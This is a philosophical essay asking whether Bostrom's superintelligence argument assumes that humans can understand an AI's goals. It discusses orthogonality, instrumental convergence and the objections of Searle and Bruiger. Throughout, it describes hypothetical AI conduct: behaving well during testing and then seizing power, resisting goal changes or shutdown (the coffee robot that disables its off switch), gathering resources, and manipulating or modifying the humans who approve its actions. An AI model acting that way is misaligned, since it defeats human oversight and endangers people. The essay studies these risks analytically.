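# Would a superintelligent AI have goals that humans can understand? An assumption in Bostrom's argument

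## Background: Bostrom's argument and three questions about goals

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every field of thought. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that building one could well lead to human extinction. In his argument, a machine without malice could cause this by pursuing some goal with great skill, if humans were in its way or useful to it as raw material.

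Anyone can state the goals in Bostrom's examples. In *The Superintelligent Will*, which sets out the part of the argument about goals, Bostrom (2012) imagined machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip machine, now usually called the paperclip maximiser, comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), where it was used to show that artificial minds need not have human motives. All these examples assume that the machine has a goal and that a human can state it. Whether this would be true of a real superintelligence is a separate question.

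### The argument in six steps

Bostrom separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. The book's argument can be stated in six steps using these two terms. The chapter numbers follow an argument map from a university seminar, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*.

1. Machines could become superintelligent. Several technical routes lead there, so the failure of one would not rule it out (chapters 2 to 5).
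2. The rise could be fast, and the first superintelligence could gain enough power to shape the future as it pleased (chapters 4 to 6).
3. Its final goal could be almost anything, because great intelligence does not bring any particular goal with it (chapter 7).
4. Whatever its final goal, it would probably have reasons to pursue certain instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources (chapter 7).
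5. Human beings consist of usable matter, depend on resources that the system could use, and might try to stop it. Its instrumental goals would therefore bring it into conflict with them (chapter 8).
6. Human extinction is therefore a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence (chapter 8).

The reasoning behind step 2 comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom quotes. Good observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at such activities would also design better machines than any human could, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, add that hardware could make the change more sudden. If computing power keeps growing while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write, there will be enough cheap hardware to run huge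 numbers of copies once the software works, and the copies could quickly outnumber people. Bostrom compares humans after that point to gorillas now, whose fate depends more on what people do than on what they do themselves.

Step 3 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, so the name suggests a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where possible agents can sit almost anywhere. The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's fairly narrow definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out which actions lead to a given result). This definition excludes wisdom and moral insight. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, compares it with the way economists use the word "rational". A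 philosopher may think something is wrong with a person whose great wish is to count all the blades of grass in the world, but an economist asks only whether the person's wishes are consistent and whether the person acts on them. Bostrom's notion is close to the economist's and also requires the agent to be very good at getting what it wants.

The phrase "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easy each is to build. Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that cares about human welfare.

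Step 4 is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. He discusses five. An agent has a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on its own survival, because if it still exists in the future it can keep working for its goal. It has a reason to protect its final goal from change, because it would stop working for that goal if it came to want something else. It also has a reason to seek greater intelligence, better technology, and resources such as matter, energy and computing power, because each makes success more likely. Even a modest goal sets no clear limit on the resources an agent could use. Bostrom's example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could spend more resources on checking repeatedly that there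 are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will keep checking if it has nothing better to do.

A machine that cares only about the decimals of pi has no hostility towards people, but it needs computers, which take matter and energy that people also need. People may also try to switch it off. The machine will cooperate as long as cooperation is the best way to get more decimals. If it comes to expect more decimals from destroying the human species, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". In his 2014 book he adds that an unfriendly machine would have a motive to behave well while its makers are still testing it, so good conduct during testing is weak evidence of what it will do once it is powerful. In 2012 Bostrom pointed to "some potential dangers" in building such an agent, but in the book he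 called catastrophe a plausible default.

### Beliefs, desires and goals

Steps 3 to 5 rely on what philosophers call belief-desire psychology, a way of explaining action that people apply to one another every day. *Belief, Desire, and Action*, an essay on the website of the philosopher Colin McGinn, gives the example of someone who takes an umbrella when leaving the house. The person wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep off the rain. Neither the desire nor the belief explains the action alone, because someone who had no idea that umbrellas keep off the rain, or who felt like getting soaked, would leave the umbrella behind. Together they do explain it, and an observer who knew about both could have predicted it.

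Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, traces the model back at least to David Hume and the idea that a belief alone will not move anyone to act. Economists use a version of it when they infer people's preferences from their choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A common refinement makes this a disposition to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. (Other theories centre on pleasure, judgements of value or learning.) Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, notes that the belief-desire account defines desire by its function, without mentioning any particular feeling. The model can therefore be applied to machines, since something in a machine might function as a desire even if the machine felt nothing.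 Muehlhauser and Bostrom accordingly leave consciousness out of their argument, because a machine without it could still steer the future towards its goals.

In Bostrom's argument, a goal plays the role that the desire plays in the umbrella case. That case also shows how final and instrumental goals are related. Taking the umbrella is a means to staying dry, which is presumably a means to being comfortable. If comfort is not a means to anything further, it is a final goal. A person can also want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. Danaher could not find a definition of "final goal" in Bostrom's book, and takes the term to mean a goal that everything else the agent does is meant to serve.

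### Three questions

Someone who says that a superintelligence might have "some goal like making paperclips" has made several assumptions at once. They come apart into three questions:

- Does the system have goals at all?
- Can humans state its goals and reason from them?
- Do its goals resemble human goals?

To ask whether a system has goals is to ask whether talk of its goals is more than a manner of speaking. Bostrom notes that people habitually read human psychology into simple devices, as when they say that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate, or that the car didn't want to start this morning. Nobody who talks this way believes that the car has desires.

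A goal is intelligible if humans can state it in their own concepts and use it to predict behaviour. Stating a goal means saying which situations would satisfy it and which would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Most likely, she wants to drink a cup soon, and would not be satisfied by a cup she doesn't drink or one she gets next year. Somebody who knows this can expect her to put the kettle on. The prediction need not be detailed. Bostrom allows that a superintelligence might find plans that no human would think of, and claims only that one could predict what it would be trying to achieve.

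A human-like goal is a goal of a kind that humans have, such as food, safety, the welfare of one's children or a good reputation. Human-like goals are easy to confuse with intelligible ones, because most of the goals people interpret in daily life belong to other people and are both. The paperclip maximiser's goal is perfectly intelligible but not human-like, because no human has ever wanted paperclips in the way that it does.

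### Four cases

The table applies the three questions to four systems. Two of them exist and two are imaginary.

| System | Does it have goals? | Can humans state them and reason from them? | Do they resemble human goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | In a thin sense at most | Yes | In content only |
| Paperclip maximiser | Yes, by stipulation | Yes | No |
| Human being | Yes | For the most part | Yes |
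| System steering towards something for which humans have no concept | Yes, by stipulation | No | No |

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. We could say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, provided one does so conservatively. For a thermostat, it makes little difference whether we do, since an engineer can predict the device just as well from its wiring. If it does have a goal, the goal is easy to state, such as keeping the room at 20 degrees. People also want rooms at 20 degrees, but they want this for comfort, while the thermostat has no further goal that the temperature serves.

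Bostrom stipulates the paperclip maximiser's goal, and readers can immediately use it to predict what the machine will do. In the 2003 paper, the machine resists any attempt to change its goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. People, by contrast, make paperclips to hold paper together and stop when they have enough.

Human goals are human-like by definition, and people state and predict one another's goals well enough to run households and governments. But stating a person's goals in full is harder. In the same paper, Bostrom describes human motivation as a collection of competing drives, desires, plans and ideals that vary with a person's state. He concludes that there is often no obvious way to identify a person's top goal, and that the person may not have one. Human goals also change, sometimes by choice. Bostrom notes that people who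 do not like children may decide to have a child, foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

We can't give an example of a goal that humans can't conceive of, because that would mean stating the goal, so we can only describe a system with such a goal from the outside. Observers might see it repeatedly bring about the same kind of outcome, work around obstacles, and return to its course after a disturbance, yet be unable to say what the outcomes had in common. A commenter on *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, put humans in the system's place, writing that they can have goals that a cow cannot even conceive of.

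How a system gets its goal is a separate question, and practice has moved away from what Bostrom's early papers describe. In 2003 Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, and in 2012 he still wrote mostly about goals that programmers set. The companies that make today's most capable systems do not write goals in this way. They train neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers, by gradually changing the numbers until the network's outputs score well. They then run the trained network as an agent that plans, uses software tools and acts over many steps. Users give the agent instructions for a particular task, but nobody has written a final goal into its code, where it could be looked up.

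## What Bostrom's texts assume, and which steps need it

Bostrom opens the 2012 paper with a warning against attributing human motives to machines. He writes that all human minds would form a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us only because we compare them with other humans. He also repeats an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Covers of old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would share the artist's tastes. Bostrom thinks an artificial mind could be less human-like in its motives than any alien. Critics sometimes accuse him of picturing a superintelligence as a kind of person. An essayist in Quillette (2024) grants that doom looks highly likely on Bostrom's premises, but calls those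 premises "anthropomorphic". This criticism is mistaken if it means that Bostrom gives machines human motives.

According to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Bostrom devised the paperclip maximiser to counter the anthropomorphic habit of imagining superintelligent machines as particularly clever maths nerds. In his 2014 book, Bostrom sums up the case for doom in a passage that Danaher quotes in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. The passage includes the claim that the first superintelligence "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals".

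### What the examples take for granted

That phrase still implies final goals, though not necessarily human-like ones. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence would have final goals and argues for this only briefly. In the 2003 paper, he writes that a general superintelligence could show independent initiative and make its own plans, so it may be better to think of it as an autonomous agent than as a tool. That a superintelligence could do this doesn't mean that every superintelligence would have goals of its own. Muehlhauser and Bostrom leave the matter partly open, since their list of research questions includes whether one could develop an advanced AI that answers questions but lacks the dangerous capacities of a superintelligent agent.

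Bostrom's 2012 paper suggests that final values might be a better way to tell artificial agents apart than bodies or memories. Software can copy itself, swap memories and download skills, so a population of artificial agents might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. If the soup had no final values, we could not identify any agents in it this way.

In Bostrom's examples, each machine has a single goal that is easy to understand, but his theses include neither restriction. Counting sand, calculating pi and making paperclips can each be described in a short sentence. When Bostrom wants to convey how "utterly non-anthropomorphic" a machine's goals could be, he again mentions counting sand and making paperclips, which a child could understand. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the single goal, arguing that scenarios of this kind tend to treat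 an intelligent agent as "a unitary optimizer", whose one overriding goal determines all the others. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require a single goal. It covers "more or less any final goal", and Bostrom also speaks of an agent's "set of motivations".

Short goals are partly a convenience for the reader, but Bostrom also thinks they would be easier to build. Muehlhauser and Bostrom mention arbitrary goals "that might be easier to specify than what humans value". This is plausible if programmers write the goal, since a goal that takes one line to explain will probably take less code to specify than human welfare. It is much less plausible for a trained neural network, because nobody writes down the network's goal, so being short in English gives a goal no obvious advantage. A goal that is simple for the network to represent might take pages to describe in English, or have no accurate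 English description.

### Three ways to predict a superintelligence

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence can be predictable even if the orthogonality thesis is true. The 2012 paper gives three ways to predict its motives, which require very different amounts of knowledge about its goal.

The most demanding one is what Bostrom calls predictability through design competence. If designers can build a system that stably pursues the goal they set, anyone who knows that goal can predict that the system will pursue it, even before the system exists. This requires that humans have stated the goal, that the engineering has succeeded, and that the goal doesn't change afterwards. A company that trains a network can state the goal it hopes for, but it has to find out whether the training produced that goal.

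Predictability through inheritance concerns digital minds copied from human brains. Such a copy might keep the original person's motives, perhaps even after improvements made it superintelligent. People predict their friends fairly well without listing everything those friends want, and they could try the same with the copy. But this method works only if the goals are human-like, which Bostrom tells readers not to expect of artificial minds in general. He also warns that the copying or the improvements could easily corrupt the goals.

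The remaining way to predict a superintelligence is through convergent instrumental reasons, and it requires the least knowledge. Bostrom says it can work "even if we know virtually nothing about that superintelligence's final goals". We need to know only that the system has some final goal, that things like survival and resources would help it achieve that goal, and that it is intelligent enough to notice this. Bostrom expects the method to become more useful as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, though he allows that even a superintelligence might not be fully rational about means in every domain. But in a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher writes that convergence makes superintelligent systems only "slightly more predictable from a human standpoint".

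Bostrom's arguments still assume a little about an agent's final goal. His argument about self-preservation starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future". An agent that cared only about the next second would have little reason to protect its later existence. His argument about greater intelligence is strongest for an agent whose goals are "fairly unbounded" and which could become the first superintelligence. The argument about resources covers more cases. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use matter from elsewhere to build defences around it, or computers to work out how best to arrange it. These conditions concern how far ahead a goal reaches and whether more resources would always help, not what the goal is about. We might know that a system had a long-term goal that used a lot of energy without knowing what the goal was.

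### How little a goal requires

Bostrom concedes that a superintelligence's complexity might make it "in certain respects opaque to human analysis". He also concedes that even where we could predict what it would seek, we might not foresee "the specific actions" it would take, which could exploit undiscovered physics.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the 2014 book, describes a case in which people know a system's final goal word for word but are surprised by the means it uses. The goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". At first the system gives helpful answers, has a delightful personality and makes money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that it could achieve the goal more reliably by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Bostrom also allows that humans might not know a system's final goal. But the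 2012 paper does not discuss a final goal that humans could not understand even if someone tried to explain it to them.

Bostrom makes a stranger concession in reply to an objection. Some philosophers think that moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them. If so, a very intelligent machine might discover moral truths and be moved to act on them, which would limit the goals it could have. Bostrom replies that the machine might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or that it might be highly intelligent without acquiring such beliefs. He also suggests that it might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that it has "no clear functional analogues" to human beliefs and desires. This last reply would work, he adds, if one could build the system so that it was "motivated to pursue any given final goal".

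So Bostrom is prepared to do without beliefs and desires but not without the goal. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), Danaher objects that the last clause does little more than restate the orthogonality thesis, which it was meant to defend. Two years later, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, he says he has a hard time imagining such a system, partly because it is unclear what would count as a functional analogue of a desire.

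I think Danaher's second point goes deeper than the first.

If reliably steering events towards some outcome is enough for having a desire, Bostrom's alien system has desires after all. If desire requires more, we need to know what makes the system count as "motivated". The best clue is Bostrom's more neutral term for such a system, an "optimization process". An ant colony can settle on a short path to food although no ant has a plan of the route. A superintelligence as a whole might likewise steer towards an outcome even if no part of it works as a desire for that outcome.

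A footnote in the 2012 paper also supports this reading. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier used the term "basic drives" for tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner tug that willpower can sometimes resist. He notes that most people have good instrumental reasons to fill in their tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

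Armstrong states the assumption openly in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the orthogonality thesis. "We need to assume it has goals, of course", he writes of an artificial intelligence. He calls it very tricky to determine whether something is a goal-based agent, and settles for an informal test by which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals.

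This test is loose, since a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the rim would pass it. It also depends on an observer noticing that the outcomes are similar, which is easy with ice cream. But if the outcomes shared only a feature for which humans have no concept, the system could pass the test without anybody noticing. Armstrong excludes some very complicated goals, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent would need twenty years to check, because they would cripple the agent. He does not exclude goals that the agent could handle easily but humans could not grasp.

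### Removing one assumption at a time

Danaher and the information scientist Sebastian Benthall have reconstructed Bostrom's argument, and neither version includes a premise that humans can state the machine's goal. Danaher uses three premises (a decisive advantage, orthogonality and instrumental convergence), which correspond to steps 2 to 4. In the 2012 post he relies most on convergence, because even if intelligence did rule out some final goals, the rest could still lead to dangerous instrumental goals.

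Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, breaks the argument into more pieces and locates the threat in a fast rise to superintelligence "combined with the unpredictability of its goals". He disputes only the fast rise. He argues that a system can calculate more accurately and quickly by rewriting its own code, but only up to a limit. To keep getting better at prediction, it needs new data and hardware from the outside world.

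The table goes through the six steps of the argument, removing one assumption at a time. Its last row covers the book's proposed remedy, which is to give the system good goals.

| Step | The system has no goals | Humans cannot state its goals | Its goals do not stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines could become superintelligent | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| 2. The first could rise fast and gain great power | Stands in part | Stands | Stands, but lasting control is less likely |
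| 3. Its final goal could be almost anything | Does not apply | Stands | Stands for any one moment |
| 4. It would pursue certain instrumental goals | Falls | Stands, with less support | Weaker for long-term plans |
| 5. These would bring it into conflict with humans | Falls | Stands if step 4 does | Weaker |
| 6. Extinction is a plausible default | Loses its support | Stands if step 5 does | Weaker |
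| Remedy: give it good goals | Does not apply | Much harder | May not last |

If the system has no goals, the argument fails at step 4, because the system has nothing to gather resources for. Step 3 could still be true of other possible agents, but it would not apply to this one. Extinction could still happen in other ways, for example if people used the system as a weapon or it caused an accident, but Bostrom's argument would no longer be a reason to expect it.

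It is less clear whether step 2 needs the assumption. In Benthall's version of Bostrom's growth model, intelligence *I* grows at the rate (α*I* + β)/*k*, where α*I* is the effort the system puts into improving itself, β is the effort of outside researchers, and *k* is the difficulty of making improvements. If α is above zero and *k* is constant, growth is exponential. A system with no goals has no reason of its own to work on itself, and if α were therefore zero, intelligence would rise at the steady rate β/*k*. But the researchers could set the system to work on its own design, as they would use any other tool, which would make α positive. Intelligence could then rise quickly even if the system had no goals, although such a system could not go on to shape the future "as it pleased", because it would have no preferences.

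If the system instead has goals that humans cannot state, most of the argument still holds. People still consist of usable matter and depend on resources that the system could take. Step 3 is arguably stronger, since "almost anything" should include goals we have no words for. Bostrom's warning that people can't safely infer good goals from good behaviour during testing also applies to such a system, because it doesn't require them to know what the bad goals would be. Danaher compares this warning with sceptical theism, the view that humans can't infer from seemingly pointless suffering that God has no reason to allow it, because the reason may be beyond their understanding.

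The weak point is step 4. We can ask whether more matter and energy would help with a goal we can state, such as making paperclips, but not with a goal of which we have no concept. Bostrom's reasoning about resources is general enough that it may well extend to such goals, but the examples don't directly support extending it. The strength of the tendency is disputed even for ordinary goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the claim for agents with "most possible final goals", and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences do not establish a version strong enough for the argument about existential risk.

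If a system's final goal kept changing, its goal at any given moment could still give it reasons to gather resources. But Bostrom explains self-preservation by saying that an agent that survives can keep working toward its present goal. If the system will want something else next year, surviving until then does less for what it wants now. A plan to behave well for years and then seize power also requires a goal that lasts that long. Changing goals would not make the system safe, because each new goal could require the same resources.

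In 2003, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would protect its goal if it had the kind of explicit goal structure he recommended building. He also relied on this argument for reassurance that a machine that started out friendly would stay friendly. If goals drift, the argument no longer supports that reassurance.

In a footnote to the 2014 book, Bostrom says that people do not try to stop themselves acquiring new values partly because they are not well described as utility maximisers, meaning agents whose choices all serve to maximise a single measure of value. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 20*, a post for an online reading group, asked why an AI should fit that description so much better than humans do. Others suggested that an AI designed by humans might know its own goals better, or find it easier to modify itself. Those answers fit a system with a goal structure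 that its designers understand, which a trained network may not have.

### The remedies ask for more than the warning

In the 2014 book, Bostrom also discusses how people could give a superintelligence goals they approve of, which he calls the value-loading problem. Whether humans can state the goal matters a great deal for this problem.

The most direct method is to write the goal in code. Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and needs a utility function that measures it. No programming language has a term for happiness, so the programmer would have to define it using simpler operations, down to the contents of the computer's memory. This requires more than a goal we can understand in the ordinary sense. Most of us understand happiness well enough to predict what a friend will do to be happy, but nobody can define it that way.

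Teaching a system its goal requires less of people at the start. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 20*, Bostrom considers breeding digital agents for desirable values, rewarding a system when it acts well, and letting it pick up values from experience as children seem to. In each case, people have to recognise good behaviour but need not define it. Afterwards, though, they have to find out what the system has learned. A system that had learned to please its sponsor would behave like one that had learned to care about the sponsor until it was able to use the electrodes. To tell the two apart before then, people would have to work out the system's goal by some means other than watching its behaviour, and they could do this only if they could understand the goal.

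Another proposal, motivational scaffolding, is to start the system with temporary values and replace them once it has concepts rich enough to represent what people want. The engineers would have to find the right concept among all the others in the machine, and do so at the right time. Early on, the system might be unable to represent any value that matters to humans, and once it is superintelligent, it might resist having its values replaced. People would also have to make choices for a system that learned its values from evidence. The discussion questions in *Superintelligence 21*, from the same reading group, include which value functions such a system should consider at the outset and what it should treat as evidence about them.

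*Superintelligence 20* quotes at length from a review by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who thinks that Bostrom makes this look harder than it is. Davis argues that a machine that can manipulate people must already understand their morality, so he doesn't see why getting it to follow that morality should be a great technical problem. He suggests naming some admirable people who are now dead, so that the machine can't change their minds, and telling it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. A commenter replied that the machine could rewrite their biographies instead, and suspected that Davis was including a lot in the meaning of "disapprove".

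Davis has a point about understanding, since today's language models can use words such as "happiness" and "disapprove" competently although nobody defined them in code. But a machine can understand human concepts without having a goal made of them, just as a novelist can understand a miser without wanting money. Davis's instruction would give the machine an intelligible goal only if the machine adopted the instruction as its goal, and people would still need a way to check that it had.

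People could also state a goal indirectly. Muehlhauser and Bostrom discuss giving machines a procedure for working out what our values would be if we knew more and were wiser. They do not want to fix present values forever, because if the ancient Greeks had done that, they would have fixed their acceptance of slavery too. Humans could state the procedure but might not be able to predict or recognise its result. If the machine then did something that appalled them, they would have trouble telling whether it had found values they would come to share or had gone wrong.

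## Could a superintelligence have no desires at all?

Bostrom's argument fails at step 4 if the system has no goals. The philosopher John Searle thought that no computer could have any. In "What Your Computer Can't Know" (The New York Review of Books, 9 October 2014), his review of *Superintelligence*, he writes that superintelligent computers rising up and killing us is "not a real danger" because they would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), quotes this central passage.

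### Searle's argument

Searle separates features of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks from features that depend on people's attitudes. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives mountains and molecules as examples of the first kind and money and marriage as examples of the second. Searle thinks computation by machines is of the second kind. When a person adds 2 and 2, the addition really happens in that person's mind. A pocket calculator goes through a sequence of electrical states that count as addition only because people interpret them that way. In a passage quoted in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), he writes that "there is no psychological reality at all" to what happens in the calculator.

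Preston, who criticises this argument, traces it to the definition of computation as the handling of 0s and 1s. Engineers decide which range of voltages counts as 0 and which counts as 1, so being a 0 is not a physical property like mass or charge. Searle concludes that a physical object computes only relative to someone who interprets it.

Searle then argues that real motives require consciousness. When Garry Kasparov plays chess, he is conscious that he is playing and that a knight threatens his queen. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, was conscious of nothing, so in Searle's view it did not literally play chess. Likewise, he thinks a superintelligence could have the malicious motives we fear only if it were conscious. Searle accepts that for many purposes, such as flying a plane, the right behaviour is enough. He also finds it easy to imagine a person programming robots to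 kill everyone in sight. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* summarises this view as saying that computers are dangerous only in the way other tools are, when people misuse them.

Even if Searle is right, his argument covers only machines that get their abilities from running a program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that a machine could think if its causal powers equaled a brain's. In the review, he compares an artificial brain to an artificial heart, which pumps blood, unlike a computer model of a heart. An artificial brain would similarly have to produce consciousness, and he says we don't yet know how much of the brain's biochemistry that would take. Ned O'Gorman objects in The Hedgehog Review that an artificial heart copies a real one in only one respect, since it can't skip a beat in terror. He therefore prefers a continuum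 between models and duplicates. If he is right, a machine might share some features of human desire and lack others.

### Danger without a real motive

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) argues that Searle "has this backwards" and that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. A self-driving car can run someone over without malice, and Google took great care to make its cars safe. Hibbard also mentions that machines might tamper with whatever approves their actions, for example by modifying the people responsible for approval.

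MIRI adds that Bostrom had already set Searle's question aside, stating in a footnote that his book makes no assumption about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning mental states that are really about something. MIRI asks readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that could crush them. They would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how well it does so, but would hardly care whether it really plays chess. MIRI also cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 when its faulty software, without any malice, made millions of trades in 45 minutes.

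These replies show that a machine can do great harm without having motives in Searle's sense. They do less to support Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would gather resources and resist interference, which requires something that works like a goal. Knight Capital's software was dangerous because of a fault, and it did nothing to stop people from switching it off. MIRI says that we could drop the word "goal" and say only that the system arranges things to produce some outcomes instead of others. But such a system still selects its actions by their results, and Bostrom's prediction depends on that even if the system feels no desire.

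Searle could reply that this selection is also a matter of interpretation. That is plausible for Deep Blue, since checkmate exists only because people play chess. But if a machine covered a continent with paperclip factories, the factories would be there whatever anyone thought. The machine would also have found another route if someone had blocked its first, however people interpreted its behavior.

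Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed together with Bostrom's, pointed out in a letter to The New York Review of Books that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, yet sand is never food. He was writing about information, and he agrees with Searle that digital systems can't think, but the comparison also applies to goals. People can choose whether to describe a machine as having goals, though the machine's behaviour limits which descriptions will work.

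Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, gives a different reason to deny that machines have goals of their own. He argues that goal-seeking rests on desire and feeling, which depend on having a stake in one's own survival. In his view, the only true agents we know are organisms, which build and maintain themselves. An organism's one final goal is to go on existing, so he thinks Bostrom is wrong to treat self-preservation as a means to some arbitrary further end. On this account, a machine that does not maintain itself has only the goals its programmers gave it.

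Bruiger applies this to an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches the robot off, so Russell concludes the robot has a reason to disable its off switch. Bruiger thinks the robot would also need an instruction to let nothing obstruct its goal, and that it has no concept of its own existence. If someone ordered Deep Blue to take over the internet to play better chess, the result could be a catastrophe, but Bruiger would call the order "an insane human decision".

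Bruiger is right that a goal alone is not enough to make a machine protect itself. Deep Blue's model of the world contained a chessboard and no power cable, so it could not have planned to protect the cable. But a coffee-fetching robot that plans in the wider world might well have a model that includes its own off switch, and it could work out that no coffee will arrive if someone presses the switch. If it chooses among plans by how likely they are to end in coffee, it will tend to favor plans in which nobody does. Knowledge and planning can therefore lead it to protect itself, even if it has no stake in survival. Bruiger himself calls neural networks a "tricky" case, because nobody knows what program they are running.

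### What it takes to want something

Searle ties desire to consciousness, but most philosophical theories of desire do not. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the main theories to "language agents", which are programs built around a language model. These programs store their observations, plans and goals as text and use the model to decide what to do next.

Their main example comes from Park and colleagues, who in 2023 put a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a written backstory that gave its job, relationships and goals. It recorded what it observed in a memory file, used the language model to judge which memories were important, drew general conclusions from them, and made a plan for each day. One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what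 they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans.

On dispositional theories, the most widely held kind, the agent wanted a party. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines desire and belief in terms of each other. A person wants an outcome when they are disposed to act in ways that would usually bring it about if their beliefs were correct. They believe something when they are disposed to act in ways that would usually get them what they want if it and their other beliefs were true. An observer therefore has to work out an agent's beliefs and desires together. Given what the Smallville agent had recorded about its town, its actions did tend to bring about a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that on some dispositional theories, a much simpler program that learns by trial and error could also have beliefs.

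According to representational theories, to desire something is to have an internal state that stands for it and has the right effects. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of this approach, required that such states have content that can be true or false, that they cause things to happen, and that common-sense generalisations about belief and desire be largely true of them. The sentences in the Smallville agent's memory file seem to meet these conditions. Defenders of representational theories have long debated whether people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that these agents do think in one, namely English.

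On other theories, machines are less likely to have desires. According to the hedonic theory, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a machine that can't feel anything has no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar claim about belief, which he thinks partly consists of dispositions to have conscious experiences. A machine that had only the other dispositions involved in belief would be a borderline case of believing. Some theories, which critics call chauvinistic, define mental states by their role in a scientific account of human thought, so a machine that works very differently from a brain might not have any.

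Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer two examples against the view that desire requires feeling. A person might act purely out of duty and take no pleasure in it. If an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether they were conscious. Someone who shares Searle's view could answer that we would be tacitly assuming the aliens were conscious.

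Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled. Suppose two superintelligences make the same plans, but only one feels pleasure when its plans succeed. On the hedonic theory, only that one has desires, but both would gather the same resources.

Dispositional theories may count too many states as desires. Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw that was off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention the case because some philosophers distinguish such bare dispositions from finding something appealing. The state also involves little planning, which matters more for Bostrom's purposes. Nothing in the description suggests that Quinn would buy more radios or guard the electricity supply. Someone who planned to have as many radios playing as possible would do both, even if he found no appeal in it.

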